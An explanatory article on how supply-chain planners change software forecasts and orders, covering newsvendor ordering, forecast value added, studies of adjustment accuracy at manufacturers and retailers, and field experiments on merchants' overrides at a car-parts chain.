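# How automated forecasts and recommendations affect the decisions of supply-chain staff

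## What does the software propose, and what is left to the planner?

Demand planning means estimating how much of each product customers will want, then deciding how much to order, make or move. Supply-chain companies have widely adopted software for this work. One program forecasts demand, another turns the forecast into a proposed order, and others show warehouse staff what to pick and drivers where to go. Planners, who forecast demand or decide stock quantities, can usually change what the software proposes, as can the staff who pack and deliver the goods. In a 2015 survey, 16% of professional forecasters relied on judgment alone, 29% on statistical methods alone, and 55% on a mixture of the two, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen's *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals* (2023).

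The software comes in four kinds. Statistical forecasting extends the patterns in a product's past sales; exponential smoothing, a common method, averages past months and gives recent ones more weight. Machine learning forecasts from many inputs at once, such as prices, holidays and the sales of similar products. Optimisation takes a forecast, costs and limits, and calculates the cheapest or most profitable choice of, for example, order quantity, box size or delivery route. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can read a product description or a message about a late shipment and propose an order with written reasons. Companies can use several of these in sequence. In one arm of an experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a conventional ordering rule proposed a quantity, a language model revised it, and a person entered the final order.

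### From sales records to a forecast

Fildes and Goodwin, in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, studied one forecasting process over fifteen years at the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company. When the study began in 2004, three logistics managers prepared the initial monthly forecasts for about 350 stock-keeping units (SKUs), each a distinct product in one size or variant. The company had bought its forecasting system seven years earlier. Before that, staff often made forecasts by drawing a line with a ruler on a printed sales graph.

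Suppose one of these SKUs is a cattle medicine that sells about 100 packs a month. Its history records monthly sales, which can fall short of demand. If farmers wanted 120 packs in March and the warehouse held 90, the record shows 90. A program that treats this record as demand will forecast too little, and the low order that follows makes another stockout more likely. A person can therefore intervene first by correcting the data. At the pharmaceutical company, a logistics manager did this before forecasting, using data on orders to restore the demand that stockouts had hidden.

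Many firms have no such data, and Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated how much this can cost them. They measured regret, the extra cost of a firm's order compared with the best order for someone who knew the true pattern of demand. When past stock levels were always below the highest possible demand, a standard statistical correction stopped improving after a few dozen observations, because the records held nothing about demand above those levels. If the firm had stocked enough to observe demand in full in one of 50 past periods, its worst-case regret fell by about 23.5%, and with five such periods it fell by about 61%. So a planner who orders too much on purpose may be improving the firm's data, although the month's accounts will show only the surplus stock.

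The software uses the cleaned history to calculate a system forecast, which is the figure before anyone changes it. The pharmaceutical company's planners could alter theirs by dragging the trend line on the screen with a mouse, changing the algorithm's parameters, or changing how many past months it used. They usually kept two years of history but sometimes as little as six months, and they refitted the line until the forecast "looked right". Their reason, or at least their pretext, was that sales of a medicine climb, level off and then drop when the patent expires, while the software could extrapolate only straight lines. Changes to the settings are harder to spot afterwards than changes to the forecast itself, because the software still calculates the new figure.

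The forecast then appeared on a large screen at one of 17 monthly review meetings. The product manager's job there was to adjust it for market intelligence, such as the outcome of a tender or a competitor's plans. The forecaster could challenge the change, and staff from finance, market research and the commercial side also attended. At the meeting on animal products that the researchers observed, the figures came almost entirely from the product manager's knowledge of the market, and nobody challenged them. Managers still called the final numbers "System forecasts".

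### From a forecast to an order

Suppose the product manager has no news this month and the forecast for the cattle medicine stays at 100 packs after the meeting. The company may still be right to order a different amount, because a forecast describes what will probably happen, while an order also depends on what it costs to be wrong. A forecast, a sales target and an order can all differ and still be sensible. *Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a firm that forecasts demand of 100,000 units, sets its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and orders 120,000 in case demand runs high.

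The standard model of the order is the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. There is a single order, demand is uncertain, each missing unit has a cost and so does each surplus unit. The best order is the one that covers all demand with this probability:

best service probability = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

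If a missing pack of the cattle medicine costs the company 6 and a surplus pack costs 2, the best service probability is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, it has a 75% chance of staying below 100 + 0.674 × 20, so the company should order about 113 packs.

The hundredth pack has an even chance of selling. Stocking it avoids an expected shortage cost of 0.5 × 6 = 3 and risks an expected surplus cost of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it is worth stocking, and so is the next one. By about the 113th pack, the chance of a sale has dropped to a quarter and the two expected costs are equal, at 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Any further pack would lose money on average. Over many months, orders of 100 would cost the company about 64 a month in shortages and surpluses, against about 51 for orders of 113. If the shortage and surplus costs were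 swapped, the best probability of meeting all demand would be 0.25 and the best order would be about 87, even though the forecast was the same.

Planners do confuse the two numbers. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, distinguish the demand forecast from the demand plan, which adds service requirements, replenishment limits and revenue projections. They report that forecasters frequently build the service requirement into the forecast, even when explicitly told not to. The safety margin is then added twice. If a planner raises the cattle medicine's forecast to 113 because running out is expensive, the software adds its own 13 or so and orders about 127. The company would then meet all demand in 91% of months, when the costs justified 75%, and its average monthly cost would rise to about 61.

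A planner can also change the order without changing the forecast, by changing the assumed costs of surplus and shortage. Surplus costs (storage, insurance and loss of value) are fairly easy to find in the accounts. Shortage costs are much harder to measure because they depend on what disappointed customers do next. *Choice under uncertainty* cites research on a mail-order business where the indirect costs of a stockout, from lost sales of other items and lost future custom, were almost twice the revenue lost directly. Because of this uncertainty, some managers demand a very high service level, such as 99.99%, which would mean ordering 174 packs of the cattle medicine.

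Most goods can be reordered, so replenishment software, which plans orders to refill a store or warehouse, usually plans for repeated orders. It sets a target stock level that should last until the next delivery, subtracts what is already in stock or on its way, and proposes ordering the difference. Baek and colleagues used a rule of this type that estimates the mean and spread of demand from past data, takes the supplier's promised delivery time as given, and caps the order to keep the flow of stock steady. The rule cannot detect a lost shipment, so a planner who hears that a delivery will never arrive should override the order even if the forecast is good. More ordinary reasons to change an order are minimum quantities, bulk discounts and half-empty containers, where the software does not already allow for them.

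Some software calculates an order directly from data, without first producing a forecast. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) describes one such rule. In its linear form, the rule multiplies each input, such as price or season, by a weight, sums the results, and adds a fixed amount that reflects the balance between shortage and surplus costs. A planner using this kind of rule has no separate forecast to adjust, only the inputs and the order.

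### In the warehouse and on the road

When the packs arrive, the software assigns a shelf, lists what a picker should collect, proposes a box and puts a driver's stops in order. A packer can choose a bigger box than the one on the screen, and a driver who knows that a farm gate stays locked until noon can leave that farm for last. These overrides take seconds and need no meeting. They can also be regular enough to plan for. Baek and colleagues cite a 2022 study of warehouse packing by Sun and others, which showed the value of an algorithm that anticipates workers' departures from its instructions. Whatever reaches customers goes into the sales record, which is the starting point for next month's forecast.

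### How to count the changes and judge them

An override is any change a person makes to a system forecast or a recommendation. An adjustment is an override of a forecast, and it has a direction and a size. Moving the cattle medicine's forecast from 100 to 115 is an upward adjustment of 15%; raising its order from 113 to 120 is an override but no adjustment. The override rate is the share of forecasts or recommendations that people change, so planners who alter 70 of 350 forecasts have a rate of 20%. (In the pharmaceutical company's records for 2003 and 2004, planners adjusted 62% of the baseline forecasts for market intelligence.)

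Forecast value added is the error of the system forecast minus the error of the adjusted forecast. If a system forecast of 100 packs is adjusted to 115 and demand turns out to be 110, the error falls from 10 packs to 5, and the value added is 5. A negative figure means that the adjustment made the forecast less accurate. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, extends the comparison to every step of the process, starting from a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales. In his illustration, the average error is 50% for the naive forecast, 40% for the statistical forecast and 42% for the final forecast, after managers have changed it. The software therefore cut the error by ten percentage points, and the managers' changes raised it by two. Gilliland warns that such small differences may be due to chance. Some studies instead express value added as a percentage of the system forecast's error,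 so figures from different sources are not always on the same scale.

The calculation is simple, but it needs a record of the system forecast from before anyone adjusted it. The pharmaceutical company kept none, so Fildes and Goodwin had to simulate the missing forecasts with another program. Where records exist, the measure can be applied across different studies. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) applied a common framework to around 147,000 forecasts from six studies. The measure treats forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount as equally wrong, so an adjustment can improve accuracy and still lose money. In the example, having ten packs too few on the shelf cost the company 60, while having ten too many cost it 20.

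Private information is relevant information that a person has but the software's data lacks. A product manager who has heard that a rival's factory will close for a month has private information about next month's demand. Such information does not have to be a number. *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* reports eight experiments on newsvendor orders, four of which conveyed the manager's insight through images, colours and tones.

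### The case for intervening, and the case against

The main argument for letting people change what the software proposes is that they may have information the software lacks. A statistical method extrapolates from past data, and a special event may have little or none, so someone who knows the event is coming can improve on the forecast. This argument justifies an adjustment only when the planner has such information, not when the line on the graph just looks odd.

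Much of the variation in sales is random, and people are poor at ignoring it. At a review meeting for a human medicine, Fildes and Goodwin watched managers look for the cause of every movement in the last three months of sales, though the causes were mostly unknown or guesswork. One person said, "We always do better in November", then remembered that the previous November had been no better.

Bias is a separate problem. In a conference abstract, Fildes and Goodwin list optimism and a large error in the previous forecast among the things that prompt adjustments. Office politics can also influence forecasts, as when operations staff inflate one to avoid running out of stock or sales staff want a low one that they can beat. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, reports that orders were also biased in past laboratory studies, where people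 pulled them towards average demand even when a different quantity would have been better given the costs. For the cattle medicine, that would mean moving the order from 113 back towards 100.

Reviewing forecasts by hand also takes time. At the pharmaceutical company, forecasting took managers roughly 80 person-hours a month in meetings alone, or about 14 minutes for each SKU. Whether that is worthwhile is debatable for a firm with 350 products, but it is impractical for a large retailer, which may need daily forecasts for more than 20,000 SKUs in each of several hundred stores. At 14 minutes per SKU, a single store would take over 4,500 hours a month. Planners at that scale leave the software's forecast unchanged in nearly every case, and a planner who has information the software lacks must find the relevant forecast before the order goes out.

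## How often do demand planners change forecasts, and are the changed forecasts better?

Planners who look after a few hundred products change most of their forecasts, while those with tens of thousands change few. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts, and the sales that followed, from four supply-chain companies. An earlier version of the work, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), breaks the figures down by company. The four were the pharmaceutical company with the 17 monthly review meetings, a food manufacturer, a maker of household products and a retailer. All used simple statistical methods.

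*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) uses a much larger set of records. It examines what planners at a European grocery retailer did with 30 million daily forecasts for 2019 from the retailer's machine-learning software. The override rate appears in *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from Kühne Logistics University, where two of the three researchers worked. The table also includes a 2007 survey of forecasters and Franses and Legerstee's 2009 study of a pharmaceutical company.

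| Source | What the figure counts | Date | Override rate | Accuracy of the changed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey cited by Fildes and Goodwin | Statistical forecasts that respondents adjusted or averaged with a judgmental one | Published 2007 | 67% | Not measured |
| Fildes and colleagues, food manufacturer | Monthly SKU forecasts | 2004–2005 | 92% | Better on average |
| Fildes and colleagues, pharmaceutical company | Monthly SKU forecasts | 2003–2005 | 63% | Better on average |
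| Fildes and colleagues, household products | Monthly SKU forecasts | 2004–2005 | 61% | Better on average |
| Fildes and colleagues, retailer | Weekly SKU forecasts in two product groups | 2004–2005 | 14% and 8% | Worse on average |
| Franses and Legerstee, cited by Fahimnia and colleagues | Forecasts in a pharmaceutical company | Published 2009 | About 90% | 53.5% were worse than the model's forecast |
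| KLU, grocery retailer | Machine-learning forecasts for one SKU in one store on one day | 2019 | About 5% | 50% improved, with no gain on average |

The survey figure is a looser measure than the others because it includes averaging and relies on 149 forecasters' reports about their own work. An average rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what went into it. Pooling every forecast from the four companies gives a rate of 19%, because about five in six of those forecasts came from the retailer. But *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for practitioners about the same companies, put the average at 75%.

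The retailer's low rate may have had more to do with a lack of time than with trust in the software. According to the same article, four forecasters handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Changing 8% of them meant about 520 changes per person per week, or 13 an hour in a 40-hour week. The grocery retailer's 5% in 2019 is therefore poor evidence that planners accept machine learning more readily than older methods.

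Many of the changes were modest. The manufacturers' median increase was 20% and their median cut was 14%, though a few very large increases raised the mean increase to 58%. About a third of the adjustments in the four companies were below 10%, and Fildes and Goodwin doubt that such small changes reflect important news. In the 2007 survey, only 44% of forecasters said they checked whether their changes had improved accuracy.

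### When does a change reduce the error?

Suppose the system forecast for the cattle medicine is 100 packs, the planner raises it to 120, and demand turns out to be 108. The system forecast missed by 8 packs and the planner's by 12, so the forecast value added is 8 − 12 = −4. The planner was right to expect more than 100 but still made the forecast worse. The change would have helped only if demand had passed 110, halfway between the two forecasts. In general, an adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the adjustment needed.

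Guesswork will therefore make forecasts worse more often than better. If demand varies normally around 100 packs with a standard deviation of 20, and the planner has no other information, raising the forecast from 100 to 120 improves it in only 31% of months. A team whose changes help half the time is doing better than that, either because it has useful information or because it is correcting a system forecast that was already too high or too low. Its changes may still bring no improvement on average if the bad ones are larger than the good ones.

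### Raising a forecast and cutting it

In all four companies, the planners' results depended heavily on whether they raised or lowered the forecast. The next table shows the errors in the changed forecasts, as percentages of actual sales, which Fildes and colleagues calculated in 2006.

| Change | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
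| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, cut | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, cut | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering forecasts improved accuracy everywhere, while raising them doubled the retailer's error. When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error improved but the mean did not. This happens when many small improvements come with a few very large mistakes. For example, if three forecasts each miss by 20%, and a planner reduces two of the errors to 15% but increases the third to 60%, the median error falls to 15% and the mean rises to 30%.

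The median describes the effect of a typical change, while the mean better reflects the cost of a single large mistake that fills a warehouse. But the mean is also sensitive to extreme values, even though the researchers trimmed the most extreme 2%. If increases and cuts are weighted by their number, the manufacturers' planners lowered the mean error of the forecasts they changed by roughly 4 percentage points, and the retailer's planners raised it by roughly 13. This fits Fildes and colleagues' 2009 finding that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies.

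Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between increases and cuts. A forecast cannot go below zero, so one that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high has no such limit. For example, a forecast of 50 for a product that sells 10 is wrong by 400%. The researchers also counted how often planners moved the forecast in the wrong direction, which avoids this problem. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of cuts went the wrong way, compared with 51% of increases and 21% of cuts at the retailer. Only 36% of the retailer's smaller increases went in the right direction.

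The 2006 paper tested whether the extra demand had come, only a month late. If only the timing had been wrong, few of the adjustments in the following period should have gone the wrong way. At the manufacturers, 33% of them did, as did 43% of the increases.

Fildes and colleagues also found that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Planners who make big changes probably have more reliable information. The direction figures support this, since 74% of the manufacturers' larger increases went the right way, against 55% of their smaller ones. But the earlier paper also found that the upward bias of the final forecasts tended to grow with the size of the change.

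### Planners choose which forecasts to change

Planners at these companies chose which forecasts to review, so the reviewed forecasts were not a random sample, and some planners chose well. The forecasts that the manufacturers' planners cut had been about 14% too high at the median, and the ones they raised had been about 10% too low. At the retailer, the forecasts that planners raised had a median error of zero before the increases and were 39% too high afterward.

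Because of this selection, a gain on the forecasts that planners changed does not show what would happen if they changed more of them. The selection also rules out comparing changed forecasts with untouched ones. The manufacturers' untouched forecasts had a mean error of 60.5%, higher than that of any changed group in the table before adjustment. A naive forecast would have had an error of only 37.5%, so in a limited number of cases planners probably left alone a forecast that needed attention. Forecast value added does not reflect such omissions, because it is zero for any forecast that nobody changes, however bad the forecast was.

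How much a change improves a forecast also depends on how poor the system forecast was. When the retailer's planners cut forecasts, they reduced the mean error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have reduced it to 24.5%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the planners may have been reacting to a weak system rather than to news about the market. If so, the company could have had most of the benefit by buying better software or configuring its existing software better.

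### The same measure applied to six studies

Two of the main findings could have been peculiar to this small sample of four companies. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader test, reanalysing 147,000 forecasts. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the SKUs. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts typically helped, particularly large ones.

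"Just over half of SKUs" means that the adjustments helped overall for slightly more than half of the products. The share of individual adjustments that helped is a different figure, but it seems to be similar. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023) reports that about half of adjusted forecasts were more accurate and less biased. Neither figure measures the size of the gains and losses.

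Results also vary widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 preprint of the reanalysis, report that improvements in bias ranged from 37.5% to 77.5% and improvements in forecast value added from 16.5% to 84.4%. A company would therefore have to score its own records to learn how well its planners perform, because it cannot infer this from the average of the six studies.

The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information that the software lacked. They appeared to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had less diagnostic value. This is an inference from patterns in the numbers, because the datasets do not record why planners made changes. Companies seldom keep usable records of this. Fildes and Goodwin recount that nearly 64% of forecasters in the 2007 survey said they documented their reasons, but researchers who looked inside the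 four companies found many of the reasons written in unintelligible shorthand and none sorted into searchable categories.

Planners may have good information about a few products, such as those on promotion, even if the evidence that their adjustments help across many products is weak. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a 2013 study of a manufacturer by Trapero and others, in which adjustments could have improved forecasts during promotions but were often too large, which reduced accuracy overall. They also cite a 2019 study by Van den Broeke and others, which found that adjustments became larger and more often upward as the date of sale approached, but not consistently more accurate, even though planners would be expected to know more by then. In contrast, a 2010 study by Syntetos and others, also in the pharmaceutical industry, found that adjustments did improve accuracy.

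### Correcting the planners' forecasts afterwards

If planners err in the same way month after month, a company can let them keep adjusting forecasts and use software to correct the adjusted forecasts for their past pattern of error. Fildes and colleagues applied a debiasing procedure of this general kind to the adjusted forecasts in their six datasets, and it improved forecast performance.

The regressions in the 2006 paper make it easier to see how a correction might work. Fildes and colleagues used them to test for bias, but the same equation can also predict how far a new forecast will miss:

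actual sales − final forecast = a + b × final forecast

They divided each SKU's sales and forecasts by the standard deviation of its sales, so that products with high and low sales could be compared. Without this kind of bias, a and b would both be zero. For the increases in the retailer's larger product group, a was 0.325 and b was −0.399.

If weekly sales of a product in that group have a standard deviation of 40 units, a planner's raised forecast of 120 units equals three standard deviations. The equation then predicts an error of 0.325 − 0.399 × 3 = −0.872 standard deviations, meaning the forecast is about 35 units too high. The corrected forecast is 85. For increases at the pharmaceutical company, a was −0.120 and b was −0.063, so the same forecast would come down by only 12 units, to 108.

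The two companies differed just as much in how regular their errors were. The equation explained 45% of the variation in the retailer's errors after increases but 2.5% at the pharmaceutical company, where such a correction would hardly be worthwhile. A more complex equation, which also used recent sales and errors, explained about three-quarters of the variation for the retailer's increases. The previous week's errors improved the equation most, so planners who had forecast too high one week tended to do it again the next. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that one equation fits all the companies. Before fitting the equations, the researchers excluded forecasts with errors above 250%, which are the mistakes a company would most like to prevent.

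This type of automatic correction also doesn't account for the reasons behind a forecast, so it trims a well-founded increase as much as a hopeful one. If a product manager raises a forecast after hearing that a rival's factory will close, the correction removes part of that increase. Planners who notice the trimming may also start to pad their forecasts to compensate, which would make the correction inaccurate.

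### Do planners still help when the forecast comes from machine learning?

Most of the evidence so far concerns simple statistical software, and planners who knew about a promotion or a heatwave had a clear advantage over it. Machine-learning forecasts may already include the effects of such events, which would leave planners with less to add and create a new risk that they count the same effect twice.

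In 2019, a European grocery retailer had software that forecast demand automatically and let planners change the forecasts. Khosrowabadi and colleagues analysed its 30 million forecasts to find out which ones planners changed and whether the changes improved them. For each question, they used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to rank the factors that mattered, and a single decision tree to show how those factors worked together. Price, freshness and discounts were important in prompting changes. For example, planners paid more attention to expensive products and were more likely to change those forecasts.

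Planners changed 5% of the 30 million forecasts, or about 1.5 million. Half of the changes made the forecast more accurate, but on average the changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast for one item in one store on one day, were common and often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. The 2004 and 2005 records show the same pattern, although here the software and kind of shop were different and the forecasts were much more detailed.

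KLU reports that planners tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already allowed for. Suppose a store normally sells 40 tubs of ice cream on a Saturday, and the software forecasts 60 because its weather data shows a hot day. A planner who knows about the heat, but not that the software has included it, adds another 20, so the heat is counted twice. In a simple statistical system, the same addition would have been right. Planners who switch between the two kinds of software therefore need to know which inputs the new forecast includes, and the researchers recommend closer exchange between retailers and software providers for this reason.

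Some planners knew things that were not in the data, such as local events or competitors' actions. When they had this information, the chance that a change would improve the forecast rose above 70% in certain cases. If half of all changes helped and some identifiable groups did much better, other groups must have helped less than half the time. A company needs to predict which changes will help, and it can start by fitting a decision tree to past overrides.

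Planners seem to notice when forecasting software improves. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Planners made smaller adjustments as the algorithm's performance improved. They also lowered forecasts that had been running too high and raised those that had been too low.

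Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, studied more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery business as it introduced an AI system to forecast sales. Staff quickly came to rely on the system's forecasts and errors fell, but errors rose when staff overrode the system.

Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined data on almost a million decisions at a Central European bakery chain with interviews. They found that bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately, using local and sensory information that the system did not have. The bakers also acted on motives that had little to do with economic efficiency but were central to their craft. Judged by accuracy, a change made for such a motive would count as a failed forecast, even though the baker may not have meant it as a forecast.

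### A more accurate forecast can earn less

The bakery's system was meant to reduce forecast error, and with it overproduction. Over time its forecasts became lower and sales fell, which the error figures did not show. Fahse and Schmitt conclude that the smallest forecast error does not necessarily give the best business result. Their study followed a single business, so other changes in its trade may have contributed to the fall in sales. But a shop that bakes fewer loaves has fewer to sell, and the lower sales then make the low forecast look correct. A summary in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) mentions one benefit, a reduction in waste.

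The same mechanism may make cuts to forecasts look more accurate than they were. Suppose that customers want 108 packs of the cattle medicine, the system forecast is 100, and a planner lowers it to 90. If the company then stocks only 90, it sells 90, and the records show a perfect forecast. This could explain some of the advantage of cuts over increases, unless the company keeps data on the orders it could not fill. It is unclear how much of the advantage it explains, and it could hardly explain why half of the increases went in the wrong direction.

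The score also doesn't account for the different costs of shortages and surpluses. In the example where the planner raised the forecast from 100 to 120 and demand was 108, the value added was −4. A missing pack costs this company 6 and a surplus pack costs 2. If the company stocked exactly what was forecast, the system's 100 would leave it 8 packs short, at a cost of 48. The planner's 120 would leave it with 12 surplus packs, at a cost of 24, which is half as much even though the forecast was less accurate.

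But the company should not stock only the forecast amount. If its software adds the proper safety margin of 13 packs, the two orders become 113 and 133, and the surpluses cost 10 and 50, so the planner's change loses money. Whether an inaccurate increase does harm depends on how the next program uses it, which planners may not know. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, 64% of forecasters in the 2007 survey considered a forecast that was too low to be the more costly mistake, so some of the upward bias in company records may be meant to avoid running out.

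A more accurate forecast can also have no financial effect. If the medicine comes in cases of 24 packs, orders for 113 and 117 packs are both rounded up to five cases. A planner who correctly raises the forecast by four packs has then added forecast value without changing the quantity ordered.

### The dispute over forecast value added

These difficulties have led people to dispute whether companies should use the measure at all. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, Doherty (2024) accepts it as a one-off check for overconfident planners but rejects it as a permanent management tool. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, a company that sells supply-chain optimisation and would gain if firms stopped reviewing forecasts by hand. On the other side, Gilliland's 2015 guide to the measure came from SAS, which also has a commercial interest because it sells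 forecasting software.

Doherty's main objection is that forecast value added only compares numbers, so it cannot show why a changed forecast was better. Suppose the marketing department raises a forecast because of a new slogan, and sales go up. The score is positive, but sales may have risen because a competitor ran out of stock. In Doherty's view, the measure therefore records only "lucky/unlucky tweaks", however long a company collects the data.

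A planner can improve a single forecast by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a long record in which most changes helped. If each change had an even chance of helping, the probability that 120 or more out of 200 would help is about 0.3%. Such a record would be good evidence that the planner has useful information, even if nobody could say which of the stated reasons were correct. The calculation assumes that the changes are independent, and often they are not, because one successful promotion can make twenty adjustments look good at once. A company would therefore need to count events as well as SKUs. Gilliland, quoted by Doherty, warned that results from a single period are not enough to draw conclusions.

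Doherty also seems to trust the measure when its verdict is bad. In an example of Gilliland's, a forecast agreed by several departments did worse than the alternative in 11 weeks out of 13. Gilliland advises managers to find out why before deciding whether to repair the process or drop it. Doherty thinks the result justifies stopping immediately. Yet if good scores cannot be separated from luck, bad ones cannot be either. (In fact, 11 or more failures in 13 fair coin tosses would happen about 1% of the time, so both writers have reason to take the result seriously.)

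Doherty's critique also relies on the M5 forecasting competition, in which entrants forecast Walmart's sales. The 50 best methods all used machine learning, and the winner was a student with little experience of sales forecasting. Doherty therefore doubts that departments' market knowledge is worth collecting. However, the competition compared forecasting methods with one another and did not test what happens when an informed planner changes a good forecast. The grocery retailer's records come closer to testing this. They support Doherty's doubt for the average planner, but not for the cases where local knowledge raised the chance of improvement above 70%.

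The warning about incentives is harder to dismiss, because when managers judge a department by its forecast value added, its staff have a reason to change forecasts to be seen contributing. Doherty describes a sales team that makes needless changes to show its worth, and a marketing team that then feels obliged to do the same. Even advocates of the measure acknowledge this risk. A company could reduce it by scoring the process without ranking the people, but staff would then feel less pressure to stop making useless changes.

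The two sides differ less about money than they seem to. Gilliland had already cautioned that an analyst who improves accuracy by one percentage point may not be worth the salary. Doherty wants to start from the financial result, use a range of possible demand instead of a single number, and choose the order with the best expected return. Lokad's *Show me the money* sets a stricter test, under which a forecast adds value only if someone can identify the decision it changed and the money that change earned or saved. This test is better in principle, but it requires a company to know what it would have ordered otherwise and how much a disappointed customer costs. Few firms know that cost with any confidence, whereas any firm that saves its system forecasts can calculate forecast value added.

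Van Hove (2024) responded to the debate in *A Planner Centric Approach* by proposing ways to help planners make better changes. Software would check each override for signs of bias, such as its size or direction, and prompt the planner to reconsider. Planners could also see, throughout the process, an automated explanation of what was driving the machine-learning forecast. To build such prompts, a company would first need to score its past overrides, much as forecast value added does, and find out which kinds usually make forecasts less accurate.

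All the company records described here cover only the forecasts that planners chose to change, and none includes a comparison with the same business run without those changes. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a more direct test, a field experiment at a spare-parts retail chain in which overrides of the forecast raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

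## What happens when companies test overrides against automation?

A company that has saved its system's forecasts can check them against demand even if nobody acted on them. It cannot check the profit from following the system's recommendations this way, because it never saw what customers would have bought if the store had stocked what the system recommended. Suppose a retailer's software recommends dropping a brake pad from a store, a buyer keeps it, and the store sells three in a year. The buyer's decision may have added only one sale, because two of the customers might otherwise have bought another brand in the same store.

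Researchers who have only company records must estimate what would have happened if staff had decided differently. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes such a study of one product category at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were overrides that managers probably should not have made, which is about four in five overrides. This judgement is least certain when managers overrode the software to take a part off the shelf, because the store then had no sales of that part to check.

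A field experiment, a randomised trial in a working company, avoids the problem by randomly choosing the stores or products where overrides take effect. These are then similar on average to the others, even in ways nobody has measured, so a difference in profit beyond what chance would produce comes from the overrides. Staff still choose which recommendations to reject, as the planners in the company records did, but the retailer can compare rejections it honoured with similar ones it ignored.

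### Keeping a part that the software would drop

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, ran a trial of this kind with an American car-parts retailer. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and stock of these parts turns over only about once a year. Customers whose cars have broken down rarely wait for a delivery. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, weather and sales history, and flagged slow sellers for removal. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the merchants, head-office buyers responsible for what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these removals.

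The trial lasted 12 months. For each part, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the other 85%. The same brake pad could stay on sale in some stores and be removed from others, so each part could be compared across the two groups of stores. The main analysis covered 4,397 parts that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores each. Profit was the margin on sales minus the cost of holding stock, which the retailer put at 25% of a part's cost.

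The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average. They lowered profit on mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range, but raised it by more than 23% on growth-stage parts, which were new to the market. The evidence for that gain is stronger than the evidence for the average loss. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other samples and holding costs, the gain was significant at the 1% level every time, while the average loss was in most cases significant only at the lenient 10% level.

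According to George Mason University, the gain came from the merchants' contacts. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts are selling before an independent retailer has any sales history. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time. But the trial did not vary who had access to this information, so the explanation rests on the interviews and the pattern of results.

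### Changing the forecast and leaving the decision to the algorithm

In the later trial, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele, merchants could change the demand forecast for a part, and an inventory algorithm then used that forecast to make the stocking decisions. This time the researchers compared different parts, using the algorithm's own forecast for some of the 17,476 parts and, for the rest, the forecast as one of 24 merchants had left it. The two groups were similar on the five characteristics the researchers checked. The largest gap was in markup, which was very slightly higher for the merchants' parts, but the gap fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

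Profit was 4.92% higher with the merchants' changes. The researchers use merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability to explain where the gains arose. Merchants should have more motivation to think carefully about parts that earn a lot, more opportunity to improve forecasts for parts with little sales history, and more ability when a large supplier can tell them about the market. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that these three groups of parts benefited most.

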